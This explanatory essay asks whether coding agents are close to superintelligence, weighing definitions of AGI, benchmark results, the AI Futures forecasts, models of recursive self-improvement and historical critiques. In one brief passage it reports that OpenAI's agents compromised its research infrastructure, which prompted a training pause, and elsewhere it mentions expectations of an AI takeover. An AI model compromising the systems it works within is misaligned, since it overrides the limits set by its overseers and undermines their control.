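# From coding agents to superintelligence: what a credible route must show, and how to judge claims that little remains

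## What is claimed, and the terms needed to judge it

A coding agent is an AI model that uses tools to work through a software task in many steps with little human help. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in practically every field. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) lies somewhere between the two and matches people across a wide range of mental work, though writers disagree about which people and which work. During 2026, investors, company heads and commentators have argued that coding agents already amount to AGI or very nearly do, and a few conclude that little remains before superintelligence. Others reply that necessary abilities are missing, or that nobody can measure the remaining distance. Much of this disagreement arises because people have different endpoints in mind, as three of the best-known claims show.

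### Three claims

In January 2026 the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital declared in *2026: This is AGI* that long-horizon agents (agents that keep at a task for a long stretch) are "functionally AGI", and named coding agents as the first example. It defined AGI as "the ability to figure things out". Sequoia said this requires (1) knowledge, which a model gets from its initial training, (2) the ability to reason over that knowledge, and (3) the ability to try something, see that it failed and try again. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code had supplied the third only weeks earlier. Sequoia acknowledged that its definition was an investor's, not a technical one, and that agents still "charge confidently down exactly the wrong path". It guessed that they could work reliably for about 30 minutes. The definition doesn't compare agents with people, so it doesn't distinguish the ability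 of a mediocre employee from that of a brilliant one.

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, made a blunter claim. On 6 September 2026, three days after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, he wrote on X that "AGI has arrived" and congratulated OpenAI. The rest of the post, which Duprey (2026) reproduced in *Jensen Huang Declares "AGI Has Arrived"*, was about how many Nvidia chips had gone into the model and how many more were on the way. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of such claims, replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions" and was attempting "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat" (quoted in Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*).

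Marcus was right about the definitions. Huang had accepted a definition in March, when the podcaster Lex Fridman asked whether an AI could start a technology business and grow it to a value of $1 billion. Huang thought AI could already do this, but he pointed out that Fridman had not required the company to stay that valuable, according to Fortune (2026). On an earnings call in August, Huang said only that AGI had arrived "for many tasks", and called such milestones "kind of senseless". By September he was claiming that AGI had arrived, without qualifying the claim or giving a test for it. Nvidia had put $30 billion into OpenAI in February, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026). That financial interest is a good reason to want Huang's definition in writing, though it doesn't make his claim false.

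The consultant Alan D. Thompson keeps a public tally, *Alan's conservative countdown to AGI*, which stood at 98% in July 2026. Its endpoint is the ability of an average person, including physical skills. Thompson added the latest point for a Google DeepMind model that controls humanoid robots, and assembling IKEA furniture is still an open item. A coding agent could get much better at coding without bringing that item any closer.

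Sequoia meant a worker who can be left alone for half an hour, Huang at one time meant a billion-dollar company, and Thompson meant a median human with hands. None of these is superintelligence, so anyone who cites the claims as evidence that superintelligence is close still has to show that the remaining step is short.

### How a coding agent works

Suppose a shop's website charges the wrong tax whenever a customer enters a discount code, and a programmer asks a coding agent to fix it. The agent's model only produces text. A program around it, called a harness, runs the commands the model writes and sends the results back to it.

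The agent first searches the code for the places that compute tax and reads those files. It writes a short plan to subtract the discount before computing the tax, then add a check for this case. It edits the file and runs the project's tests, which are small programs that compare what the code does with what it should do. One test might now fail because the refund page relied on the old order of the calculations. The agent then reads the error message, revises its edit and runs the tests again, stopping when they all pass. A real job may take hundreds of such steps. When the record of them grows too long for the model to process at once, the harness condenses the older part into notes.

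An agent can also write its own checks. ARC Prize, a foundation that builds tests of general intelligence, describes an example in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Astra could execute code while it played an unfamiliar maze game with guards. It first wrote a program to find its way through the maze, then added one for the rules of combat and another to model the patrols. It used a further script to compare its predictions with what happened on the board.

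Sequoia's main example was a recruiting job, not a coding one. A founder asks for someone to lead relations with software developers. The agent searches LinkedIn, switches to conference talks on YouTube, compares the speakers with their Twitter accounts, and after 31 minutes has one candidate and a draft email. The loop resembles the coding loop, but it has no check equivalent to a failing test. If the agent has picked the wrong person, nobody will find out in those 31 minutes, and perhaps not for a year. The inference that agents which succeed with code will do as well at this kind of work therefore needs its own evidence.

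### AGI and superintelligence

The physicist Mark Gubrud first used the term AGI in 1997, for systems that rival the human brain and could do nearly any job that needs human intelligence. Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, independently coined it in 2001 (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, 2026). The word "general" distinguished AGI from programs that do one thing, such as play chess. It refers to breadth, the range of tasks a system can do, which is separate from how well it does them. Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* contrasts the pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow, with the first large language models, which were general though barely articulate. Anyone who cares mainly about breadth can reasonably hold that AGI arrived years ago. Most current definitions also require a level of ability, which they set by comparison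 with people.

What it means for a machine to match human ability depends heavily on which people it is compared with. Thompson's short definition is a machine that performs like the median human. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025) requires the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult" and divides that into ten abilities, including reasoning, memory and perception. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 57% on its scale. Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose comparing a system with a representative sample of adults who finished secondary school. They distinguish sharply between beating the sample's median on all ten of the mental faculties they identify and reaching the 99th percentile on all ten.

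"Superintelligence" stretches even further. Thompson applies it to a machine at the level of an expert human in practically any field. The forecasting group AI Futures, whose definitions Todd sets out in *Do we already have AGI?*, wants far more. Write *M* for the ability of the median professional, *B* for that of the best humans and *S* for the machine's. AI Futures' condition is then roughly

*S* − *B* = 2 × (*B* − *M*)

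at virtually all cognitive tasks. In chess, with round numbers, a typical grandmaster might have a rating of 2,500 and the world's best player 2,850. The gap is 350 points, so a superintelligent player would need 2,850 + 700 = 3,550. Chess has a rating system that allows the sum. Law, biology and novel-writing have nothing comparable, and there the definition conveys a sense of scale more than a test that anyone could run.

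| Endpoint | Set by | What a system must do |
|---|---|---|
| AGI, median human | *Alan's conservative countdown to AGI* | Perform at the level of an average person |
| AGI, well-educated adult | *A Definition of AGI* | Match such an adult across ten mental abilities |
| Superintelligence, weak | *Alan's conservative countdown to AGI* | Perform like a human expert in practically any field |
| Superintelligence, strong | AI Futures, in Todd | Beat the best humans by twice their own lead over the median professional, at virtually all mental tasks |

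The labels aren't even ordered consistently. AI Futures has a separate name for AI that equals the top experts at virtually everything, and places it before superintelligence. A system could therefore meet Thompson's weak definition of superintelligence and still be one stage short of it on AI Futures' scale. Thompson also has a stricter definition of AGI, which includes physical abilities and requires a machine to be as good as or better than any human in practically every field. Read literally, that is a higher bar than his definition of superintelligence. "Superintelligence" without a qualifier is best kept for the strong sense, AI far beyond the best humans in practically every field, since that is what people are arguing about when they ask how much remains.

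GPT-6 Astra shows how one system can be close to one endpoint and far from another. The research firm Forrester published its own criteria for AGI in August 2025. The lowest stage, "competent AGI", is a system that works within a specific domain under close supervision, and Forrester later judged that Astra just passes. ARC Prize, which defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, declined to call Astra AGI.

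Marcus prefers a list of ten tasks that he drew up with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher. They would count eight successes as strong evidence of generality, according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). One task is to write an Oscar-calibre screenplay, as Roytburg (2026) reports in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*. Forrester complains that several of the ten look more like superintelligence than AGI, and sceptics can move the endpoint further away as easily as enthusiasts can bring it closer. The complaint seems fair for the screenplay at least, because hardly any well-educated adult could write one.

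### What the best agents can do, and what a score means

As of December 2026, the best agents do expert work in software and mathematics, and they build the tools they need as they go. In the spring, Todd called them expert-level at coding tasks of several hours, which now understates their ability. Astra, released on 3 September, scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. Within days, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to OpenAI, a stronger internal model produced the proof, and Astra then formalised and verified it. The proof still awaited independent scrutiny when AGI Society relayed this account. The agents' abilities are also clearly uneven. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, whose tasks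 an agent carries out through a computer's command line.

Figures like these come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that let researchers compare systems with each other or with people. ARC-AGI-3, the ARC Prize benchmark that did most to set off the September claims, consists of small turn-based games without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. About 500 members of the public played the games before launch, and people can solve all of them. Earlier in 2026 the leading models scored around 1%. Astra scored 99.9%, and in a run at its highest effort setting it needed fewer moves than the median human player on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected such efficiency to keep separating people from machines, and acknowledged that it no longer does.

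Astra's other score on the same games was 62.7%, and the difference came from the harness. In ARC Prize's standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write as it plays. The higher score came from a harness that preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. In that harness, Astra scored 96.7% even with its reasoning effort set to "none", well above its best result in the standard harness at full effort. The games therefore measured, to a large extent, how well the model and harness together retained what the model had already worked out.

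The relevant figure depends on the use. Burnell and colleagues argue for testing the whole system, since outsiders often cannot separate the parts, but they admit this is a little like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent on picking up a calculator. The 99.9% figure is the relevant one for a firm that wants the job done. ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should manage with the standard harness, and 62.7% is more informative for anyone who wants to know whether a model can decide for itself what is worth remembering.

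Even the higher score doesn't show mastery of what the benchmark is meant to represent. The games have fixed rules, definite goals and an end, and ARC Prize itself cautions that they lack the open-endedness of the real world. On other benchmarks, a model may have seen the questions, or close variants of them, during training, and a test meant to isolate reasoning may reward something else. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue more generally that people mistake high scores for the flexibility that general intelligence was supposed to mean. That is a fair warning about what to infer from scores, though it doesn't show that the flexibility is absent. A full score can also hide later progress, because the test can't register any further improvement.

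Anyone who holds that coding agents are most of the way to superintelligence therefore has to describe a route from one to the other. They would have to name the endpoint, identify what it requires that today's agents cannot yet do, and explain how agents would become able to do it, whether through more training, through new methods or by taking over the research themselves. They would also have to explain what a percentage of the remaining progress could mean, since a percentage needs a starting point, an end and a unit that stays the same size throughout.

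## The case that the gap is small: agents that automate AI research

People who think the gap is small expect coding agents to take over AI research, much of which consists of writing code and running experiments. They expect that research to supply whatever is still missing, and few of them think agents would become superintelligent just by getting better at code. The route runs from today's coding agent to an automated coder, which does all the programming in an AI company, and then to an automated researcher, which does a researcher's whole job, including choosing what to study. Large numbers of automated researchers would then speed up AI research, which would lead to superintelligence.

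Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, states the conclusion about as boldly as anyone. Earlier in 2026, Dwarkesh Patel, who debates the subject on his podcast, would have said that superintelligence was most of a decade away. In November he wrote that AI as good as the best human AI researchers was only a couple of years away, and possibly a couple of months. He expects AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field soon after that, by 2030 and perhaps as early as 2027. He calls this superintelligence, though it falls short of the strong sense of the term.

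The AI Futures Project has worked out the route in unusual detail. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells the story of a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) gives numbers for that progression. The dates below assume that the first milestone arrives in March 2027.

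| Milestone | What the AI can do | Time people alone would need to reach the next milestone | Speed-up factor for AI software progress | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | The coding in AI research, as well as the best human but faster and cheaply | 15% chance of none, otherwise 4 years | 5 | March 2027 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | The whole job of the best human AI researcher, faster and cheaply | 19 years | 25 | July 2027 |
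| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research, vastly better than the best human | 95 years | 250 | November 2027 |
| Superintelligence | Every mental task, much better than the best human | – | 2,000 | April 2028 |

To get the dates, Kokotajlo and Lifland first estimated how long people would need for each step without AI help or additional chips. They then divided that time by the speed-up AI would provide, which grows along the way. They estimated that people would need about 19 years to go from a superhuman to a superintelligent AI researcher. The same work would take nine months at 25 times the normal speed and four weeks at 250 times, so the forecast allows roughly four months.

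Kokotajlo and colleagues' forecast is very uncertain. Their 80% range for how long humans alone would need to complete the final step runs from 2.4 years to a million years, and their range for the arrival of superintelligence runs from June 2027 to beyond 2100. They acknowledge that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment". They later added that 2027 had been the single year they considered most likely, and that their medians were somewhat later.

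### The automated coder

Better coding leads directly to this milestone. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines it as the point where an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The superhuman coder in the table has a stricter definition: with 5% of its computing budget, a company must be able to run 30 agents for every human researcher, each finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's top coder. Both require agents to complete long tasks reliably and at a low price. Much of this work comes with a way to check the result, which makes it easier to train on. Kokotajlo and Lifland point out that some of it doesn't, such as writing secure code that captures what the scientist in charge meant.

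The AI Futures Project has changed its dates considerably. In December 2025 its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's earlier model had. By April 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo's median had moved earlier again, from late 2029 to mid-2028. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they raised to about 75% in July. At 65%, the transition from automated coding to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. Forecasts that shift by years within a few months need wide error bars, but the scenario was specific enough to grade, and most of its qualitative predictions were on schedule.

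An automated coder would speed up research even if people still chose every question. Kokotajlo and Lifland supposed that coding would go about 100 times faster, and estimated that AI software progress as a whole would then go about five times faster. The overall gain is much smaller because coding is only part of the work. If coding takes half of a 100-hour research cycle, making it 100 times faster still leaves a cycle of 50.5 hours, since people must decide what to try, wait for the experiment to run and make sense of the result. That only roughly doubles the pace, so a fivefold gain requires more than shorter cycles. Part of the difference comes from setting priorities differently, since a team that gets its code almost at once has less reason to work on several projects at once just to keep its chips busy.

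### From writing code to choosing what to study

Kokotajlo and Lifland divide AI software research into implementing experiments and selecting them. Selection includes having ideas, ranking them and interpreting results. They expect selection to be harder to automate, because there is less data to learn from and no quick way to tell whether a choice of experiment was right.

They considered several ways in which a superhuman coder might become a superhuman researcher:

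- It might already be one, or very nearly (15%). People are bad at guessing which skills machines will find hard, and a great scientist may differ from a great engineer mainly in knowledge.
- It might need new training exercises, such as managing a team of agents or predicting an experiment's result before it runs (25%). People working alone would need about two years to build these.
- The exercises might also need far more computing than the coder's training did (30%). People alone would need about five years.
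- The obstacle might be scientific (30%). Research may require learning from very few examples, or a way to train without clear right answers. They guessed about five years for this too.

Two people who take the short route very seriously estimate only about a one-in-seven chance that an AI with the necessary coding skill could also automate AI research without further work. Otherwise more work would be needed, but they forecast a short delay because automated coders would help with it.

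Patel grants that AI has been much better at settling well-posed problems than at asking new questions, but he thinks this matters less than it seems. His evidence comes from mathematics, where AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours without being good at asking questions. He attributes this kind of work to great persistence and an ability to connect ideas from neighbouring fields. An AI that works through long lists of conjectures gives mathematicians only part of what they want, because they want understanding. The same kind of work would be enormously valuable to AI companies, which want a recipe that trains a better model. Patel cites the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, has argued to him that people could have invented it two years earlier from ideas already in circulation.

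This is probably the best argument for a short step from coder to researcher. Its weak point is that checking research ideas can take a lot of compute. A computer can verify a formal proof with little computation, but testing a training recipe requires a training run, sometimes a large one. A company with limited chips can't try everything its agents think of, so somebody has to choose which ideas to test, and choosing well is the skill in question. Patel's case is strongest if small experiments reliably predict what will work at full scale.

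OpenAI's public goals describe the same step. The Information reported that on a livestream in autumn 2025, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, predicted AI that could do research at the level of an intern by September 2026 and more advanced AI research by March 2028. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached the first goal by its own measurements. OpenAI defined a research intern as a system that can carry out "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company also said it was making strong progress towards an automated researcher by March 2028. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) explains that this system would set its own research questions and run experiments with less human supervision.

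An intern in this sense is a very capable coding agent working on questions that someone else has picked. At OpenAI, people still set the research priorities, judge which ideas to pursue and decide whether to scale up a system. Very little of what the coding agents wrote was high-level planning. Humans intervened at least once in more than half of the tasks that agents completed successfully and that would take a person four to eight hours. The announcement is therefore good evidence that coding agents can do much of the implementation in AI research, but it provides little evidence on whether they can select the experiments, which is most of what the 2028 goal adds.

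### The forecasts of November 2026

In August 2026, Kokotajlo, the most bullish member of the AI Futures Project, gave a 50% chance that a superhuman AI researcher would exist before 2029. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now thought one was likely to arrive during 2027. They define the milestone as roughly the point where a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI than have the world's best human team without AI. Their forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown.

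A report from METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, did most to change their minds. METR estimated that AI progress at Anthropic was running at about twice its historical rate, and attributed most of the increase to AI. Lifland and colleagues converted this into a speed-up factor of 1.7 from AI alone. Even in their model's most aggressive forecast from less than three months earlier, the chance of reaching that factor by November was below 4%.

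They then estimated in several ways when the superhuman researcher would arrive. Extending the recent growth in research taste, meaning skill at choosing experiments, gave July or September 2027. Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI had automated gave late 2027, and extending people's own reports of how much AI speeds up their work gave mid-2028. They also kept only the runs of their full model that matched the factor of 1.7, which gave a median of February 2027. Also requiring a factor of just 1.2 in May made the date later, because it implied slower growth than the model usually produced.

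The agreement between these dates is weaker evidence than it looks, because several of the methods use the same METR estimate and others rely on Anthropic's figures or on self-reports. METR would not have been surprised if the true rate of progress were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the old one. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted much of the evidence METR relied on most, so outsiders can't properly check the estimate. Lifland and colleagues published in a hurry and warned of possible modelling errors, though they thought these very unlikely to undermine the main conclusions. They reached no firm view on why their earlier model had predicted progress that was too slow.

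Some people outside the group hold similar views. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano now expects very rapid progress very soon, considers an AI takeover possible within 6 to 12 months, and wants developers to pause.

### When the loop feeds itself

Suppose automated researchers exist. Better AI then adds research effort, while each further improvement becomes harder to find, and the pace depends on which effect is stronger. Economists who study innovation have a standard equation for this, and *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) applies it to AI. Write *A* for the quality of AI software and *R* for research effort. Then

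dA/dt = A^(1−b) × R^a

The exponent *a* describes how much extra research effort speeds up progress. If *a* were 1, doubling the number of researchers would double the pace. A lower value is more realistic because researchers duplicate one another's work and compete for the same chips. At 0.4, doubling their number makes progress only 32% faster. The exponent *b* describes how quickly good ideas become harder to find. If *b* were 0, past progress would not reduce the growth rate. At 0.32, each doubling of *A* cuts the growth rate by about 20% if effort stays the same.

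Now let AI do the research. If better software halves the computing that each AI needs, the same chips can run twice as many automated researchers, so *R* rises in proportion to *A*. Putting *A* in place of *R* and dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate:

(1/A) × dA/dt = c × A^(a−b)

Here *c* is a constant. If *a* is larger than *b*, the growth rate rises as the software improves. If *b* is larger, the growth rate falls, although the software keeps improving. If they are equal, growth is exponential. The size of the difference also matters, as three cases show. Each starts at one doubling a year.

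| a − b | Growth rate after *A* doubles | Time until growth is ten times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.39 | 31% higher | 3.3 years |
| 0.08 (*a* = 0.4, *b* = 0.32) | 6% higher | 16 years |
| −0.10 (*a* = 0.4, *b* = 0.5) | 7% lower | Never |

The first case uses a figure from *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, and software has to double about 8.5 times before growth is ten times faster. The second uses the default values in *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, and software has to double about 42 times for the same increase. Both cases meet the condition for acceleration, but only the first resembles what people usually mean by an intelligence explosion.

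Published estimates don't settle which case is right. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, defines the returns to research as *a* divided by *b*, so a value above 1 means acceleration. The most detailed study to date, by Erdil and colleagues in 2024, found returns of about 1.25, and the *GATE* values come from that study. But it measured fields with available data, such as computer vision and computer chess, and the returns at the frontier of AI may differ. *GATE* also allows for roughly a tenfold range of uncertainty in *b*. Centred on 0.32, that range would run from about 0.1 to 1, so *b* could be well below or well above *a*, which is 0.4. Google DeepMind judged the evidence inconclusive and recommended preparing for acceleration anyway. Its paper also cites a survey in which AI researchers gave a median probability of 20% to explosive growth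 two years after human-level machine intelligence.

The condition is less decisive than it seems, because automation also brings a one-off jump in research effort. If a company went from human researchers to AI equivalent to 100 times as many, an *a* of 0.4 would immediately make progress about 6.3 times faster, whatever the value of *b*. With *b* at 0.5, progress would then slow, but software would have to become 100 million times better before growth fell to its original rate. People who expect very fast progress can therefore be right even if the feedback loop never sustains itself, provided the jump is large and the equation holds over such a range.

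It may not hold. The equation has no separate term for the chips that experiments use, so a shortage of them can appear only as a low *a*. *A* also combines two kinds of improvement, doing the same tasks with less computing and doing tasks that AI previously couldn't do. Only the first obviously makes *R* rise in step with *A*. Coding skill doesn't directly affect either exponent. The exponents depend on how hard good ideas are to find and how much extra researchers get in each other's way, and an excellent coder still faces both problems.

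### From automated researcher to superintelligence

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), by a team mostly at Google DeepMind, examines how AI might go beyond human level. It starts from AGI that matches the median human on most mental tasks and ends at superintelligence. To qualify as superintelligent, a system must outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010, and it should need perhaps a tenth of the time.

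They describe four pathways, which can run in parallel:

- **More computing.** Chips improve about 1.5 times a year for the same money, spending on them has grown about 2.5 times a year, and algorithms need about three times less computing each year. Multiplied together and rounded down, that is a tenfold increase in effective computing every year, or ten billionfold over a decade if it lasted.
- **New methods.** Researchers might replace today's large pretrained networks with something better, which makes this pathway almost impossible to forecast.
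- **Collectives.** Many AGIs could divide up work as people in a company do, while sharing what they learn far more quickly.
- **Recursive self-improvement.** AI could write better code and designs for its successors. It could also produce proofs, tools and training data for them to build on, or specialise in ways that free up resources for further growth.

The most persuasive part of Genewein and colleagues' case is that a company with one human-level AGI can run as many copies of it as its chips allow. They find it hard to argue that millions of copies, each working much faster than a person, would fall short of superintelligence, even if no single copy was cleverer than a human. On this view, most of the difficulty is in reaching general human level, and the rest is largely a matter of chips and organisation. The argument doesn't yet apply to coding agents, since a million copies of one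 would all lack the same abilities. Genewein and colleagues themselves report "relatively broad consensus" that current methods need additions to reach human-level AGI, including continual learning, the ability to keep new skills gained after training.

They also list seven obstacles and what might counter each one. High-quality training data could run out, though AI might generate more through simulation and practice. Money, energy or chips might fall short, unless AI earns enough to cover the expense or becomes efficient enough to need less. Neural networks could prove insufficient, and researchers would then need a new approach, which AI might help them find. Research may get harder as the easy discoveries run out, the effect described by the exponent *b*, but better AI might search for ideas more efficiently. AI trained on human concepts may struggle to form new ones, although large collectives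 might still go far beyond human level without them.

Evaluation is the obstacle that bears most on coding agents. Genewein and colleagues consider it one of the most plausible practical barriers to self-improvement. A system that improves itself needs a signal that shows which changes are improvements, and that signal must still work once the system is better than its human judges. Failing tests provide such a signal for code, but nobody has an equivalent for general intelligence. AI-assisted evaluation has so far been only a partial answer.

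The last obstacle is a deliberate slowdown, which the AI Futures forecast explicitly leaves out. OpenAI has already slowed some of its work on a small scale. In July 2026, after its agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks. In August it restricted work on its Astra models for security reasons, and their computing in the training under study fell by 59% in a week. Other models received about 85% of the computing Astra lost. Restricting one model may therefore do little to slow a company's overall research.

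Lifland and colleagues are much more specific about timing than Genewein and colleagues. They give a 35–65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all mental tasks, the stage they place just before superintelligence, will arrive before 2028. *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) disputes their account of the step from a superhuman AI researcher to that stage. Lifland and colleagues' model treats this step as one more milestone of AI research, so any evidence that AI research is speeding up makes their forecast earlier. People who expect a longer wait usually reject that assumption. They think progress in other fields will depend on things outside AI research, such as collecting data on work that nobody has recorded or can easily grade. METR studied only the automation of AI research, so its findings shouldn't change the minds of people who already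 held this view.

In law, for example, an automated researcher might make training ten times more efficient without learning what persuades a judge, because that information has to come from courts, clients and experienced lawyers. It might instead find a way to learn from far fewer cases, or from simulated ones, which would make the shortage of data matter much less. Proponents of the short route are in effect betting that AI research will produce such general methods, and that they will work in fields where feedback is slow and opinions differ.

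## The case that necessary abilities are missing

Supporters of the short route rely on AI research to supply whatever coding agents still lack. Critics answer with an objection nearly as old as AI, that progress so far gives no assurance of this because the missing abilities may differ in kind from the ones agents have gained.

### The first-step fallacy

In the 1950s, programs began turning Russian texts into rough English that an expert could use, and many researchers came to believe that a working translator was imminent. Bar-Hillel (1960), in *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages*, called that belief an illusion. Bar-Hillel, a logician, had probably been the only person in the world spending more than half his time on machine translation in 1952, and he had recently visited almost all the major American research groups. He wrote that they had solved many problems,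 "but just the simplest ones", and that the few remaining were very hard. The number of solved problems was therefore a poor measure of how much work remained.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (1965), in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, found the same pattern of early success followed by sudden difficulty in game playing, problem solving and pattern recognition. He blamed the assumption that all intelligent activity lies on one continuum, so that success at some activities is progress towards the rest. In his view, computers could handle rote association and simple formal systems, but would make only slight progress with complex formal systems such as chess, and no progress with everyday activities such as understanding language in context. He pointed out that alchemists had distilled quicksilver from what looked like dirt, and that this early success kept them trying to turn lead into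 gold for centuries.

Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, credits Bar-Hillel with the name "first-step fallacy" and applies it to modern AI. She repeats the best-known illustration, from Dreyfus's brother Stuart, who compared claims of a first step towards general AI to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards the moon. By this analogy, AI could improve every year and still need a different method to reach general intelligence.

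The fallacy lies in an inference, so pointing it out doesn't show that superintelligence is far away or that the path to it is wrong. It is a good answer to anyone who argues that superintelligence must be near simply because agents write excellent code. It has less force against the AI Futures Project, which describes the steps after coding and doesn't assume that coding skill alone is enough. A critic of such a forecast has to say which step will fail.

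### What today's critics dispute

In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Williams (2026) divides the case for imminent superintelligence into three claims: AI will soon automate most AI research, this will quickly produce systems far beyond the most capable humans, and the world will change radically very soon afterwards. Critics often dispute different claims among these three, even when their objections sound similar.

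In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) doubt both the automation and the speed of the social change. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks that a program can quickly mark right or wrong and its performance on open-ended ones. The way companies train agents helps to explain this gap. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin describes how a company has a model attempt a problem many times, marks the attempts automatically and trains the model to do more of whatever worked. This method gives the model much less to learn from if nobody can mark the attempts.

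AI research includes plenty of open-ended work, and Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) report in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* that agents failed at two such projects. They don't know whether self-improvement depends on this kind of research. They expect agents to keep making AI cheaper and faster to run, which is easy to check, but doubt that this alone would lead to explosive progress. They also warn that a bottleneck can go unnoticed until earlier ones have been removed. For example, it was not clear in advance how important good practice environments would be for training, or that power supplies would have to be built for data centres. This extends Bar-Hillel's point that the hard problems are left until last, since they may also be hidden until then.

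Kapoor and colleagues make a different argument, about institutions. They expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but think that people and organisations will determine how fast society changes. For instance, AI may find promising drugs much faster while clinical trials still take years. This is a reason to expect slower effects, but it does little to show that superintelligence is distant. An AI could surpass the best humans in practically every field while its first drug was still in trials. Slow institutions would hold back AI's abilities only where AI has to learn from those institutions.

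The futurist Ramez Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, disputes the word "quickly". He estimates that even if AI did all AI research by itself, the feedback loop would have only 10–20% of the strength it needs to sustain itself, whereas Erdil and colleagues' estimate was somewhat above that threshold. Naam argues that ideas get harder to find and that steady progress already takes exponentially more resources, so better AI may be needed just to keep up the pace. He also saw no signs of acceleration, but he was writing about six weeks before METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had doubled. He acknowledges that he could be wrong.

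*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) gives a mathematical reason to doubt the most extreme version of an intelligence explosion, in which growth becomes infinite at a finite date. This can happen only if the time needed to build each new generation of AI falls rapidly towards zero. If successive generations took 12 months, then 6, then 3, and so on, an unlimited number would fit into two years, but no more than 24 would fit if each took at least a month. Superintelligence doesn't require infinite growth, so this result and Naam's estimate count against a sudden arrival much more than against one by, say, 2040.

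Marcus has bet money on his doubts. On 30 December 2024, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, he and Brundage agreed that Marcus will give $2,000 to charity if AI can do eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027, and that Brundage will give $20,000 if it can't. A panel of judges will decide the outcome, and each task may use roughly $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort.

Ordinary adults can do four of the tasks: follow a new film, answer probing questions about a new novel, write accurate short biographies and obituaries, and learn almost any new video game within hours. Two require experts: writing persuasive legal briefs without invented cases, and writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description. The hardest four are writing Pulitzer-calibre books, writing Oscar-calibre screenplays, making Nobel-calibre discoveries, and translating published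 proofs into a form that a computer can verify.

*On Progress Toward AGI*, a forum thread from around the time of Astra's release, quotes Marcus as saying he knew of no AI that had succeeded at any of the ten. No panel had ruled by then, but Astra's results on unfamiliar games and its formalisation of the Navier–Stokes proof suggest that at least two are within reach. Marcus has also raised his threshold. The $100,000 bet he offered Elon Musk required AI to pass only three of five tests (Marcus, 2022).

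Others think the missing ability is learning. An employee who had fixed the shop's tax calculation would remember months later that the refund page depends on the order of the calculations, and would gradually get better at working on that shop's code. The agent that fixed it may keep notes, but it lacks continual learning, so its model is unchanged when the job ends. People also learn from very few examples. A young lawyer, for instance, can work out what a judge dislikes after three hearings.

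Patel has argued for a year and a half that missing learning abilities make models less productive. He still expects superintelligence by 2030 because he expects AI research to overcome this obstacle (*Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, 2026). Someone can therefore agree with the critics about which abilities today's agents lack but disagree completely about how long they will lack them.

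### Why the argument turns on necessity

Suppose superintelligence requires *n* abilities, and that ability *i* reaches the required level at date *t*ᵢ. Superintelligence then arrives at

*T* = max(*t*₁, *t*₂, …, *t*ₙ)

The necessary ability that takes longest to develop determines the date. If that ability is continual learning, agents could become ten times better at coding without bringing *T* any closer, unless that improvement helps somebody solve continual learning.

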